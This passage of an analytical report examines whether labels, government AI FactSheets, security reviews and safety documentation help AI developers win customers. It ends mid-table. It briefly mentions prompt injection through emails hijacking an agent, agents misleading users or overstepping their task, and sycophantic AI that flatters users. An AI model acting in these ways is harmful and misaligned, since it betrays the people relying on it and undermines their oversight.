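A gain of 0.64 points would still matter if it carried over to purchases, but nobody in these experiments bought or used anything, and MyJob is fictional. Job applicants also rarely choose which system screens their applications, so it isn't clear what an intention to use MyJob would mean in practice.

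Other researchers have found weaker effects or none. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, reported that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification seals more than other kinds but understood them least. A literature review in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, describes the evidence on labels as mixed. It suggests the reason may be a "trust tipping point", where labels help systems people regard as fairly untrustworthy but add nothing once trust passes a certain level. If that is right, a well-known developer has less to gain from a certificate than an obscure one, which would also fit Dranove and Jin's argument about brands.

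The identity of the issuer could explain some of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the certificate after a panel of experts checked the system. A system card lacks such a strong endorsement because the developer writes it. Practitioners also seem to care about who the issuer is. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly developers and other technical staff, and showed them labels that rated image-recognition models on properties such as predictive quality and energy use. The interviewees' trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible the certifying body was, though they disagreed about whether a company could certify itself.

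Fischer and colleagues also showed the interviewees the research paper, the Hugging Face model card and several other reports on one of the same models. The interviewees liked the labels because they were simpler. "Looks like I'm looking for a washing machine at the store," one said approvingly. The sixteen interviewees had volunteered through a public call about AI labels, so they were probably unusually keen on them, and some already knew the researchers. But they had enough technical knowledge to read a model card and still valued having less to read.

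Studies disagree on whether labels matter more when the stakes are higher. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found stronger effects in high-stakes situations. De Almeida and colleagues, who used some of the same scenarios with a British sample, found that a certificate helped a music recommender about as much as it helped a system that screens job applications. They suggest that people treat the label as a general sign of credibility and assume that whoever issued it has already considered the risks. If so, the label saves buyers effort, but they aren't weighing the particular dangers that a long safety report describes.

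Any advantage may not last once people have used the product. According to a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, the online study *Certified But Imperfect* had 644 participants work with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Certification raised their trust at first and made them less vigilant, but the effect faded after they had used the system. That would make a certificate much more valuable for winning a first trial than for renewing a contract.

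### Missing labels and bad news

The theory of unraveling, covered in the previous section, depends on buyers assuming the worst about a seller who discloses nothing. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that they don't. The study showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic light indicating low, intermediate or high trustworthiness and others with no label.

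A better colour raised trust, acceptance, intention to use and the amount people said a product was worth. Unlabelled products did about as well as those with a yellow light, even though all participants had read an explanation of the labels and rated both labelled and unlabelled products, so they could have wondered why some had none. Only a company with a green-light product would therefore have a reason to disclose, since one with a yellow light would gain nothing and one with a red light would do better to stay unlabelled.

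The traffic light also worked even though Pfeuffer, who described the seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, deliberately didn't tell participants how the criteria combined into a colour or where the thresholds lay. A good label improved people's opinion of the product but not of the brand. Participants who knew more about AI trusted the green products more and the red ones less than other participants did. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer whose customers are specialists, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also respond to a better report.

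Lacking a certificate can hurt a developer more when a competitor has one. Some of de Almeida and colleagues' British participants rated an uncertified system alongside a certified one, while others saw only uncertified systems. The first group was less willing to use the uncertified system, by 0.29 points on the seven-point scale. Such an effect would mean that the first developer with a credible certificate improves its own reputation and harms its competitors'. But the study told participants which system had no certificate, and a procurement officer would have to notice that without help.

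An experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much a developer might lose by admitting to a flaw. Sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them too readily. One warning told people that the system was sycophantic, and another described the effects of sycophancy. Both slightly reduced trust and lowered people's stated willingness to return, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. A drop of 0.15 puts the average person who saw the warning at about the 44th percentile of those who didn't. A plain notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect.

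The warnings made people think slightly worse of the system but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. That is worrying if disclosure is meant to protect users, but it suggests that a developer can admit to a flaw of this kind without losing much business. The warnings were also far more prominent than anything on page 90 of a system card. Corporate buyers could react quite differently, because they may have to explain their choice if something goes wrong.

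### What people will pay

Some experiments ask people to trade money for privacy, or for information about it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) did this with hypothetical subscriptions. Respondents chose between two AI assistant plans six times, and could reject both each time. The plans varied randomly in monthly price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Dividing a feature's effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar change in price gives the feature's value in dollars.

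Respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. These are large sums for a consumer subscription. The estimates exclude choices in which the respondent rejected both plans, so they apply only to people who would choose one.

The respondents were valuing product features, and they took the descriptions as true. Documentation accounts for part of that value only when a customer would otherwise be unsure whether the product has the feature. If a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that staff read the conversations, a statement that convinces them otherwise is worth about half of $11.20, or $5.60 a month. The statement is worth nothing to a customer who already believed it. A company whose staff do read conversations would lose customers by saying so clearly. A single believable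 sentence could have all of these effects without a longer document.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used real money to test whether people choose differently depending on how precisely they know a risk, a factor most label studies leave out. The 610 participants could choose an ordinary basket of products or one that an AI system had personalised using their data. The personalised basket paid more at first, but the data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer the participant a worse deal in a later bargaining round. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

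A comparison group faced the same financial risk as a random surcharge, with no leak, so that the effect of privacy could be isolated. When participants knew the probability was exactly 30%, about half chose the AI, whether the risk was a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only the range, significantly fewer accepted the risk of a leak than that of a surcharge. The midpoint of the range was also 30%, so the vagueness itself seems to have put people off.

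Of all the experiments here, this one gives the best reason to think that a more informative document could win customers. A developer might write that its agent "may be vulnerable" to prompt injection, or publish the share of attacks that succeeded in testing. If business customers behave like these participants, some who hesitate at the vague warning would accept the risk if they saw the number, even if it isn't especially good. However, the participants responded to precision about one risk that mattered to them, and a document can supply that in a line. They also had no reason to doubt the figure, whereas a developer that reports results from its own tests has to persuade readers that the tests were hard enough.

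At the end, participants could bid for a privacy label that would reveal with certainty whether the AI system in a second round was safe. Under the standard method used, each person stated the most they would pay and bought the label at a randomly drawn price if that price was no higher than their bid. The bid didn't set the price, so participants had no reason to understate what the label was worth to them. The average bid was higher than the label's theoretical value. By contrast, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which many shoppers wouldn't pay even a modest premium for a more private option.

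The label's unusual reliability probably explains some of the difference, as does the harm being purely financial and only minutes away. It is also too early to treat the bids as revenue for a developer. Participants paid for information about a supplier they hadn't yet chosen, and the label would have hurt an unsafe supplier. The label also gave them only a verdict, with no report to read.

Trust in AI may have more effect on whether people pay at all than on how much they pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents for everyday tasks, people with greater trust in AI had higher odds of being willing to pay something each month (odds ratio 1.52). Among those who would pay, trust had no significant relationship with the amount. If documentation raised trust, this pattern would suggest that companies could gain customers but not charge each one more. But the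 survey measured trust in AI overall, not the effect of documentation, and people who like AI may be more willing both to trust it and to spend money on it.

### Grades in older markets

Restaurants, hospitals and food manufacturers have had to disclose quality for much longer than AI developers, and their customers respond to the disclosures. In a review of this research, Erlei, Cau and colleagues report that prominent hygiene report cards lead restaurants to improve their practices and lead more customers to choose those with higher grades. Published ratings of health insurance plans change which plans people join. In certification experiments, buyers also pay considerably more for quality that a credible third party has verified.

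These cases favour a simple verified grade. Diners look at a restaurant's hygiene grade without reading the inspector's notes. The notes still matter, because the grade would be worthless without a proper inspection, but diners reward the restaurant for its grade. A restaurant with a top grade wouldn't obviously sell more dinners by also publishing a ten-page account of its refrigeration. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a rating that customers could compare, issued by an independent body that had read the 212 pages.

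Mandatory disclosure can also reveal poor results that voluntary disclosure leaves out. When nutrition labels were optional, manufacturers of healthier products tended to use them and the others often didn't. Compulsory labels also identified the less healthy products, and demand shifted. Most AI safety documentation is still closer to the optional label, so a buyer comparing several developers may find the worst results missing.

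Grades can also distort behaviour. Public report cards in healthcare influenced both providers and patients, but they also led to risk selection, in which providers avoid patients whose likely poor outcomes would lower their scores. An AI developer under similar pressure could drop a test that its model was likely to fail, or define the model's intended use narrowly enough to exclude difficult cases. More detail in the underlying report would make this easier for regulators or auditors to catch, but not for customers, who look mainly at the grade.

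Erlei, Cau and colleagues caution that most of this evidence comes from fairly simple goods whose quality people discover through use. Diners know whether they enjoyed a meal and sometimes learn whether it made them ill. AI customers seldom learn about severe failures through use, which makes an outside grade more useful to them but also much harder to get right.

Business certificates give even less information than a restaurant grade. A certificate for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, or ISO 27001, which covers information security, shows only that a supplier passed an outside check. If certified companies win more orders, buyers are rewarding them for passing, however narrowly they passed.

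## How city and county governments use suppliers' AI fact sheets

Many US cities and counties ask companies that want to sell them AI to fill in a form called the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local government agencies, wrote it to find out how a product works and whether it is safe to use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed officials and suppliers about the form and scored 39 completed copies. Most suppliers disclosed little about their training data or test results. One supplier said that sharing more brings better opportunities, but the researchers didn't measure whether suppliers with fuller forms won more contracts.

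### The form and when agencies ask for it

San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 after suppliers hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, according to the coalition's history page, *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting. By April 2026, the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, Andrews reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (2026).

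Agencies that asked suppliers for the AI fact sheet on their own struggled to get it at first, but they had more success as a group, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*. Apparently suppliers often didn't think a single city's business was worth the effort or risk of answering. This is some evidence against a large reward for detailed documentation, because a supplier that expected good answers to win the contract would have gladly given them.

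The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data, performance and governance, and each supplier decides how much to write. The form covers a finished product, such as a chatbot for residents or a tool for reviewing building permits. The AI model inside the product often comes from another company.

In a March 2024 guide, the GovAI Coalition compared the AI FactSheet to a nutrition label and said that procurement officers require it from suppliers during a purchase. In practice, agencies vary. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes how San José first sorts proposed purchases by risk. The city approves low-risk systems quickly. For a high-risk system, it does an impact assessment and requires a FactSheet, which its cybersecurity and privacy teams review before testing begins. A thorough FactSheet therefore doesn't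 qualify a high-risk product for the quicker approval that low-risk products get.

### How the researchers studied it

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, ten from government agencies and nine from suppliers, for 60 to 90 minutes each. None of the suppliers had more than 200 employees, and one was a single person, so the interviews include no first-hand accounts from companies like OpenAI or Anthropic.

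The researchers also collected 39 forms that suppliers had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, including some that weren't public. Two researchers scored the answers separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and then settled their disagreements. They gave a 1 for little or no relevant information, a 2 for partial disclosure and a 3 for substantive disclosure.

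The researchers recruited interviewees through the coalition and took part in its meetings as volunteers. The low scores are more striking because the suppliers had all chosen to join a disclosure scheme, so they were probably keener on disclosure than most.

### What suppliers disclosed

Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for. Of the 39 forms, 16 got the top score for describing intended use and its limits. Suppliers were much vaguer about training data and performance.

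| Score | Training data: forms | Example | Performance: forms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | 21 | "High accuracy" in internal tests, with no figure |
| 2 | 10 | Web pages that government customers had published | 18 | Precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90% |
| 3 | 7 | A random sample of text from free accounts, with identifying details removed | 0 | None |

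The 21 forms with the lowest score for performance gave no results, though 18 of them named a measure, such as accuracy. (Kuehnert and colleagues give the number of lowest-scoring forms as 22 in one passage, which would leave 17 in the middle row.) None of the suppliers that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so officials couldn't use the figures to compare products.

Some suppliers answered the performance question with business results. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. A city might reasonably care more about time saved than about a technical score, but the figure doesn't measure how often the reports were wrong.

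No form earned top marks for performance and no supplier gave a full account of its testing, so the sample can't show whether such an account would win customers. Suppliers may not have expected to profit from one, although some may have had no good tests to report.

The two performance examples in the table both come from suppliers of chatbots for government staff. One reported a figure of 79.5% and admitted that it had missed its target, while the other claimed high accuracy without giving a number. If officials reasoned like the sceptical buyers in Grossman's theory, they would assume the second supplier was hiding a poor result, and the first would benefit from its openness. But officials might equally prefer the product with no visible flaw. Comparing the two chatbots' sales would be a small test of the claim that buyers reward detail.

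### Three purposes for one form

Interviewees wanted to use the form for several purposes, which call for different answers. Many suppliers used it to show their product's value. They knew that the coalition put completed forms in a searchable public registry, where customers might first come across the product, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Their answers included promises to "revolutionize government operations" and to provide "tireless" support. Some officials were happy with this emphasis. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know how the product solved the problem and didn't care about the programming, so another page on training data would have no value for that reader.

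Other officials wanted to judge quality, which was the coalition's original aim. They looked for evidence on training data, bias and whether a supplier would keep training its system on the city's data. Most suppliers also supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would distinguish good products. But both groups admitted that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret very detailed answers. Milgrom described the same limit on the buyer's attention. It reduces the benefit of each extra page even when the buyer wants to know more.

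Governments and suppliers also used the form to start a relationship. A city privacy specialist recalled a supplier that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out. An incomplete answer can be useful because it gives officials something to follow up on. If a supplier writes that it manages bias through human review, an official can ask who does the review and what they check. Kuehnert and colleagues consider this the most realistic use of the form and recommend independent audits, pilots and system testing to judge quality.

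If they are right, a supplier needs to write enough to start a conversation, and the most important details come out later, in meetings. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by Ravit Dotan, one of the study's four researchers, advises suppliers to show that they can hold a substantive discussion, because this "could get you meetings and demos down the road". A good form could plausibly lead to these, but the study didn't count meetings or demonstrations.

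### Why suppliers held back

Suppliers were very aware that public-records laws let people request documents a government holds. One said that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act, and that answers could end up with a competitor. Small companies without much legal support worried most. Suppliers were especially protective of the instructions they write for a model, their internal rules of thumb and their methods of fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with further training). One supplier described its methods as "our edge".

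These are fears, and Kuehnert and colleagues give no example of a competitor obtaining a form through a records request. Governments also sometimes protect suppliers' information. Kim and Kesari mention an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying the formula was a supplier's trade secret. But a supplier deciding what to write still has to consider that its answers might be disclosed, and it may not know in advance which ones an agency would withhold.

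An early GovAI Coalition plan included an agency-only view of which suppliers were transparent. By November 2024 the coalition had decided on a public registry, according to its *Year in review* (2024). This adds to suppliers' exposure because competitors can read a public form without making a records request. The decision made the form more useful as advertising but riskier as a place for technical detail, which fits the pattern of answers in the 39 forms quite well.

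Suppliers also couldn't answer some questions. Many build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 that another company trained, and don't know what data that company used or how it was licensed. Several interviewees suggested adding standard answers for common models, since "everyone is using GPT". A system card from the model's developer might not help, since some omit this information. Anthropic's long June card, for example, left out the training data.

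Suppliers that didn't train the underlying model have a better excuse for leaving out details of its training data than for leaving out test results. A company that sells a permit-review tool can run it on old applications, count the mistakes and publish the error rate without revealing its methods. Competition and public-records law may discourage a supplier from reporting a poor result, because it would become public, but a supplier with a good result would have little reason to withhold it. Few suppliers gave a usable figure, which suggests that many either hadn't tested carefully or didn't think officials would reward them for providing one.

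### Evidence of a reward

The most direct evidence that governments reward detail comes from one interview. A supplier said that, in its experience with state and local government, sharing more leads to a "better opportunity". The study's labels suggest that the supplier was a one-person company selling an AI governance platform, and such a company has more reason than most to value disclosure. The same supplier gave the warning about competitors and records requests, so it evidently thought openness was both profitable and risky. It is unclear from the interview which effect was larger.

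Kuehnert and colleagues report that a completed FactSheet has become an initial requirement for suppliers that want to join the coalition or sell to member agencies. But in the GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition*, private members are only "encouraged" to submit FactSheets. A retired sign-up form for the registry, the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information*, included a pledge by companies to complete a FactSheet for each AI system they intended to sell to government and keep it current. The sources may differ because practice changed over time, or because the requirement applies only to the registry and some agencies.

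Even a strict requirement would reward a supplier for having a form rather than for how detailed it is. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete and doesn't assess their technical quality or accuracy, so a supplier could meet that standard with 23 vague answers. Membership also has limited commercial value, because the coalition keeps companies out of activities that may involve procurement to avoid disqualifying them from later contracts.

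Suppliers have been slow to publish their forms in the coalition's registry, even though a listing gives them free publicity. By November 2024 the coalition had published 23 forms, well short of its twelve-month goal of 100 submissions, and was asking members to invite their suppliers. The registry probably understates how many companies have filled in the form, since some may give it only to the agency that asked. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of suppliers. Still, if listings regularly led to sales, the coalition shouldn't have needed to ask its members for help.

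Officials often seek assurance about a supplier from a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines how a service company controls security and related risks, or from certification to an ISO standard. Kuehnert and colleagues describe these as rough guides to whether an organisation follows sound basic practices. Corporate buyers use them too. Neither document covers the FactSheet's main questions, because a company with well-secured servers can still sell a biased model. But an outsider has checked some of the supplier's practices, and an official without technical training can use the result. A city therefore has good reason to give a recognised certificate more weight than a vague FactSheet, and a supplier with a limited budget might do better to pay for the certificate than to improve its FactSheet.

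State contracts show little sign of demand for detail either. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 5.3% concerned transparency, including audit rights and reporting duties, 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability, and 77% were boilerplate. These shares don't show how the states chose suppliers, and one well-written clause can matter more than many routine ones. Still, the low shares suggest that states seldom turn an interest in openness into binding terms for suppliers.

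One of Kim and Kesari's cases casts more doubt on the claim that openness helps suppliers win contracts. Michigan bought an automated system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later replaced it with one from Deloitte, at a projected cost of about $78 million over ten years. Neither contract had meaningful provisions on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari observe that after a failure, agencies may turn to more established suppliers that seem credible, even if they cost more. Agencies can therefore end up choosing a supplier for its reputation rather than its documentation.

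Kuehnert and colleagues didn't record who bid, who won or at what price, and they didn't compare suppliers that filed a form with similar ones that didn't, so their study doesn't show whether a thorough FactSheet wins contracts. A follow-up could match each form's scores with the supplier's later sales to coalition members. But with only 39 forms, it could detect only a very large effect, and any link might arise because better-run companies both write better forms and sell better products. An agency could run a cleaner test by showing some evaluators a thin form and others a detailed one for the same product, then comparing the scores they give it.

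### Badges and faster processing

The researchers asked interviewees about ways to make the form more worthwhile for suppliers. The interview guide in the study's appendix lists certifications, badges, a preferred place in a marketplace and faster contract processing. In one version, someone would score each form for quality, and higher scores would earn higher badges with better benefits. The researchers also asked officials what a supplier should have to do to earn a "GovAI Stamp of Approval". These were ideas for discussion, and the study doesn't report how many interviewees liked them.

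A tiered badge would reward detail, which a rule that suppliers must file a form does not. It would also have the form's weaknesses. Suppliers would have a reason to write more impressive answers, and the coalition would need people who can tell whether those answers reflect sound testing. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone. Their wording implies that the coalition is considering some kind of certification, but they don't describe one in operation.

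There is no clear sign that the coalition has introduced any of these benefits. In November 2024 it listed "streamlined review, purchasing, and usage" of AI among its future aims. The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* describes the committee that works with suppliers as helping them to document and share their products, but mentions no badge or fast track. The coalition has given suppliers some informal recognition, in a June 2024 slide that celebrated and named its "first vendors practicing transparency". It is now becoming an independent non-profit and plans to share further updates at its December summit, which GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* lists for 9 and 10 December.

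The AI Contract Hub is the closest thing to faster processing. The GovAI Coalition launched it with the company Pavilion in February 2025 to streamline AI purchases, according to *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* (Andrews, 2025). The hub includes cooperative agreements, which let one agency buy on terms that another has already negotiated. The time saved would mostly benefit companies that already have such an agreement, regardless of how good their FactSheets are.

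Kim and Kesari want states to go further and require suppliers to provide a fact sheet to win or renew a contract, and to update it whenever they retrain the model. They also expect standard templates to shorten negotiations, though they give no measurements. Many of the 39 forms would fail their proposed requirements, because the sheet would have to include performance figures, known limitations and bias audit results. Suppliers would have to disclose more to keep doing business with the state, but the rule would not reward them for disclosing more than it required.

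Procurement law could also restrict preferential treatment. In an undated Q&A from the GovAI Coalition, a participant from Portland said the city's procurement team had advised that vetting AI suppliers can be illegal in Oregon because of laws on transparency and fairness to suppliers. The coalition replied that it had heard everything from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done", and that much depended on what an agency asked and how it got the information. A badge that gave some companies priority would probably face closer legal scrutiny than a form that every bidder fills in.

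## What corporate buyers ask for, say and spend

A company buying AI mostly checks what will happen to its own data, and system cards contain little about that. Surveys and payment records suggest that capability, price and data terms have moved a lot of business between developers. Any effect of thorough safety documentation is too small, or too mixed with other causes, to see, even though companies should be the buyers most likely to reward it. Public procurement law doesn't bind them, so they are freer than governments to favour a supplier they trust.

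### How a security review works

Suppose a bank's customer service department wants an AI agent to read and sort incoming email. It takes the request to the procurement office, which brings in the security team, the privacy lawyers and, at a large bank, specialists in model risk. The security team sends the supplier a questionnaire, asks for its certificates and audit reports, and follows up on weak answers. Meanwhile, the lawyers negotiate what the supplier may do with the emails and who pays if something goes wrong, and engineers may run a trial. The bank can then refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as blocking the agent's access to account numbers.

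For many buyers the main evidence is a SOC 2 report, the accountant's report on security that city officials also use. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months and lists failures, such as a former employee who could still log in. A buyer who reads that list can favour the supplier with fewer failures, but this rewards good security rather than detailed documentation. If the buyer only checks that the report exists, it serves as a minimum requirement.

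ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certifier checks that the organisation has put someone in charge of these systems, that it assesses their effects and that it deals with the problems it finds. The certificate doesn't grade any model, so two developers with very different models can both hold one. Certification is pass or fail, and a longer system card doesn't affect the result.

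### What the questionnaires ask

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes standard questionnaires that a supplier can fill in once and give to every customer. An older one for cloud services in general, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v3.1*, has six questions in a row on audits and attack tests. They ask whether:

- customers can see the supplier's SOC 2 report or something similar
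- the supplier tests its network against attack at least once a year
- it regularly tests its applications in the same way
- it carries out internal audits in line with industry practice
- it carries out internal audits at least once a year
- it has external audits at least once a year

None of the seven main parts of Anthropic's September system card is about any of these. The test is slightly unfair, since readers wouldn't expect a chapter on audits to cover model safety.

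The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire for AI suppliers is a better one. The latest version, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), came out in June and covers governance, security, privacy and operational resilience. Two of its controls are "Establish audit policies" and "Implement model integrity checks". In security, an integrity check usually means confirming that nobody has tampered with something, not testing how a model behaves.

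The questions follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of policies and technical measures that an AI supplier should have. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025), the matrix incorporates parts of ISO/IEC 42001 and of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, so a supplier certified to either can probably reuse much of its earlier work. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Seventeen of the domains come from the Alliance's general cloud matrix, and the new one is model security. If the objectives were spread evenly, model security would have about 14 of them, or 6%. The share of AI questions is higher than that because the other domains also contain some controls specific to AI, but most of the structure would also apply to suppliers of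 ordinary software, such as payroll systems.

For the bank with the email agent, the questions might divide up like this:

| What the bank wants to know | Usual source of the answer | How far a system card helps |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the supplier keep our emails, and who can read them? | Contract and data policy | Very little |
| Will it train models on them? | Contract | At most a general statement |
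| How soon will it tell us about a breach? | Contract | Not at all |
| Are its servers and staff accounts secure? | SOC 2 report | Very little |
| Who pays if the agent leaks a file? | Contract | Not at all |
| Can instructions hidden in an email hijack the agent? | System card, the bank's own tests | A good deal |
| Might the agent mislead us or go beyond its task? | System card, the bank's own tests | A good deal |
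| How accurately will it sort our emails? | The bank's own trial | General benchmarks only |

The two questions a card answers well are important. Anyone can send the bank an email, so anyone can try to hijack its agent, and a SOC 2 report is unlikely to cover how the model would respond. If one developer publishes the share of attacks that succeed and another doesn't, the bank has a good reason to prefer the first, or at least to question the second. But the bank needs only that number and a description of the test, which a ten-page extract could provide about as well as the full 212 pages.

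### What a faster signature is worth

Good documentation could also pay by shortening the review, so that contracts start bringing in money sooner. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about $21 billion at an annual rate. If all of that growth came from new contracts, and better documentation brought every one of them forward by a week, Anthropic would gain about $400 million. This rough upper limit is more than the $256 million that a two-week launch delay cost in the earlier break-even example.

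These assumptions are very generous, because much of the growth probably came from existing customers using the models more, and a card that helps with two questions out of eight is unlikely to save a week. If a tenth of the growth came from new contracts, and each started one day sooner, the gain would be about $6 million. That is less than the $10 million assumed in the same example for preparing the documents, even before subtracting the cost of serving the customers. A current SOC 2 report and a completed questionnaire would probably save reviewers more time, and a supplier needs those anyway.

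### The fight over stored conversations

An AI developer can lose business quickly over its data terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all conversations with Fable and Mythos, its most powerful models, for 30 days. A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The consultant's company works closely with Anthropic, so this is unlikely to be a competitor's exaggeration.

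Executives worried that their trade secrets would leak to competitors, or that AI developers would use them to build competing products. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they don't train on business customers' data, but the worries persisted. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir added to them in July by warning companies not to rely on frontier developers, although both firms sell their own AI products.

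OpenAI took advantage of this in August by repeating its offer of zero data retention for business customers and previewing Private Safety Processing, a feature that lets customers store the data themselves. In November, Anthropic partly gave way and let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

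Anthropic's rule was probably a safety measure, since stored conversations let a developer look back for misuse it missed at the time. If so, customers treated a safety measure as a defect. That makes sense if the measure mainly protects strangers while the customer bears the risk of a leak, and we would expect it under Grossman's definition of quality as whatever satisfies the buyer. More detailed documentation might have reassured some customers by explaining who could see the data and why. But they objected to the rule itself, and changing where the data was stored addressed that directly.

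### What buyers say in surveys

Surveys by investment firms are often quoted as evidence, though these firms usually own part of a company they ask about. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at US companies in 2024. When it asked why they switched models, 46% named security and safety and 42% named performance.

This answer covers both data security and the safety of a model's behavior, so it is weaker evidence that buyers reward safety documentation than it seems. A manager who moved to a supplier with better encryption would have chosen it, as would one who moved to a model less likely to give dangerous advice. Judging by the questionnaires, data security was probably the more common concern. The four-point lead is also within the survey's margin of error, which is about four points for each figure even if all 600 people answered the question.

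Performance mattered more in Menlo's later surveys. In its mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders, 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, and about two-thirds had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo concluded that performance drove these decisions.

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Anthropic's rival OpenAI, reached a similar view. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies and attributed Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models, while 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2. Executives who chose Anthropic for software development and data analysis consistently mentioned how fast its models had improved.

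| Survey | Date | Sample | Who ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 2024 | 600 IT decision-makers in the US | Investor in Anthropic | 46% switched for security and safety, 42% for performance |
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | About 150 technical leaders | Investor in Anthropic | 11% had changed supplier, and performance drove choices |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Investor in OpenAI | Anthropic's newest models drove its gains |

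The two investors agree about performance but not about which company receives the most business spending. Menlo's December 2025 report put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. A month later, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that sell AI coding tools, which are heavy users of Anthropic's models. Both figures should be treated with caution because each investor ranked the company it had invested in first.

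Wang and colleagues' survey contains some evidence that trust matters in purchasing. About 65% of the executives preferred to buy from an existing supplier when they could, citing trust, easier integration and simpler procurement. Even with an excellent system card, a new supplier still has to go through the security review that an existing one has already passed, so the preference favors Microsoft for being there first. The executives also said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had increased their trust by being more accurate and easier to follow, so this trust came from using the product.

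The Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026, which found that companies most often judged AI by productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). The analysts also say that buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security. The percentages don't measure how companies choose between suppliers, since a company could judge an AI project by cost savings and still rule out a supplier it thought unsafe. But they do mean that a purchasing manager who picks the better-documented model will have to explain the choice to people who look mainly at output and cost.

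### Did a safety reputation sell?

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes monthly figures on which AI developers its customers pay. These figures are more useful than surveys because they record purchases. The sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a million-dollar contract (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The sample also leans towards technology companies and misses large corporations that manage expenses through other providers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

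Early 2026 seemed to test whether a safety reputation attracts customers. OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of Defense while Anthropic was publicly disputing how the department could use Claude, and many people sided with Anthropic. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported that 24.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in February, up from about 4% a year before. OpenAI had its largest monthly fall on record. About 70% of businesses buying AI for the first time and choosing between the two chose Anthropic.

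The timing weakens the case. OpenAI announced its agreement in the last days of February, so nearly all of that month's payments came before the backlash. Anthropic's 4.9-point gain in February must have had some other main cause. (Ramp writes "4.9%", but Anthropic had averaged about 1.7 points a month over the year, so a record gain must be in percentage points.)

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
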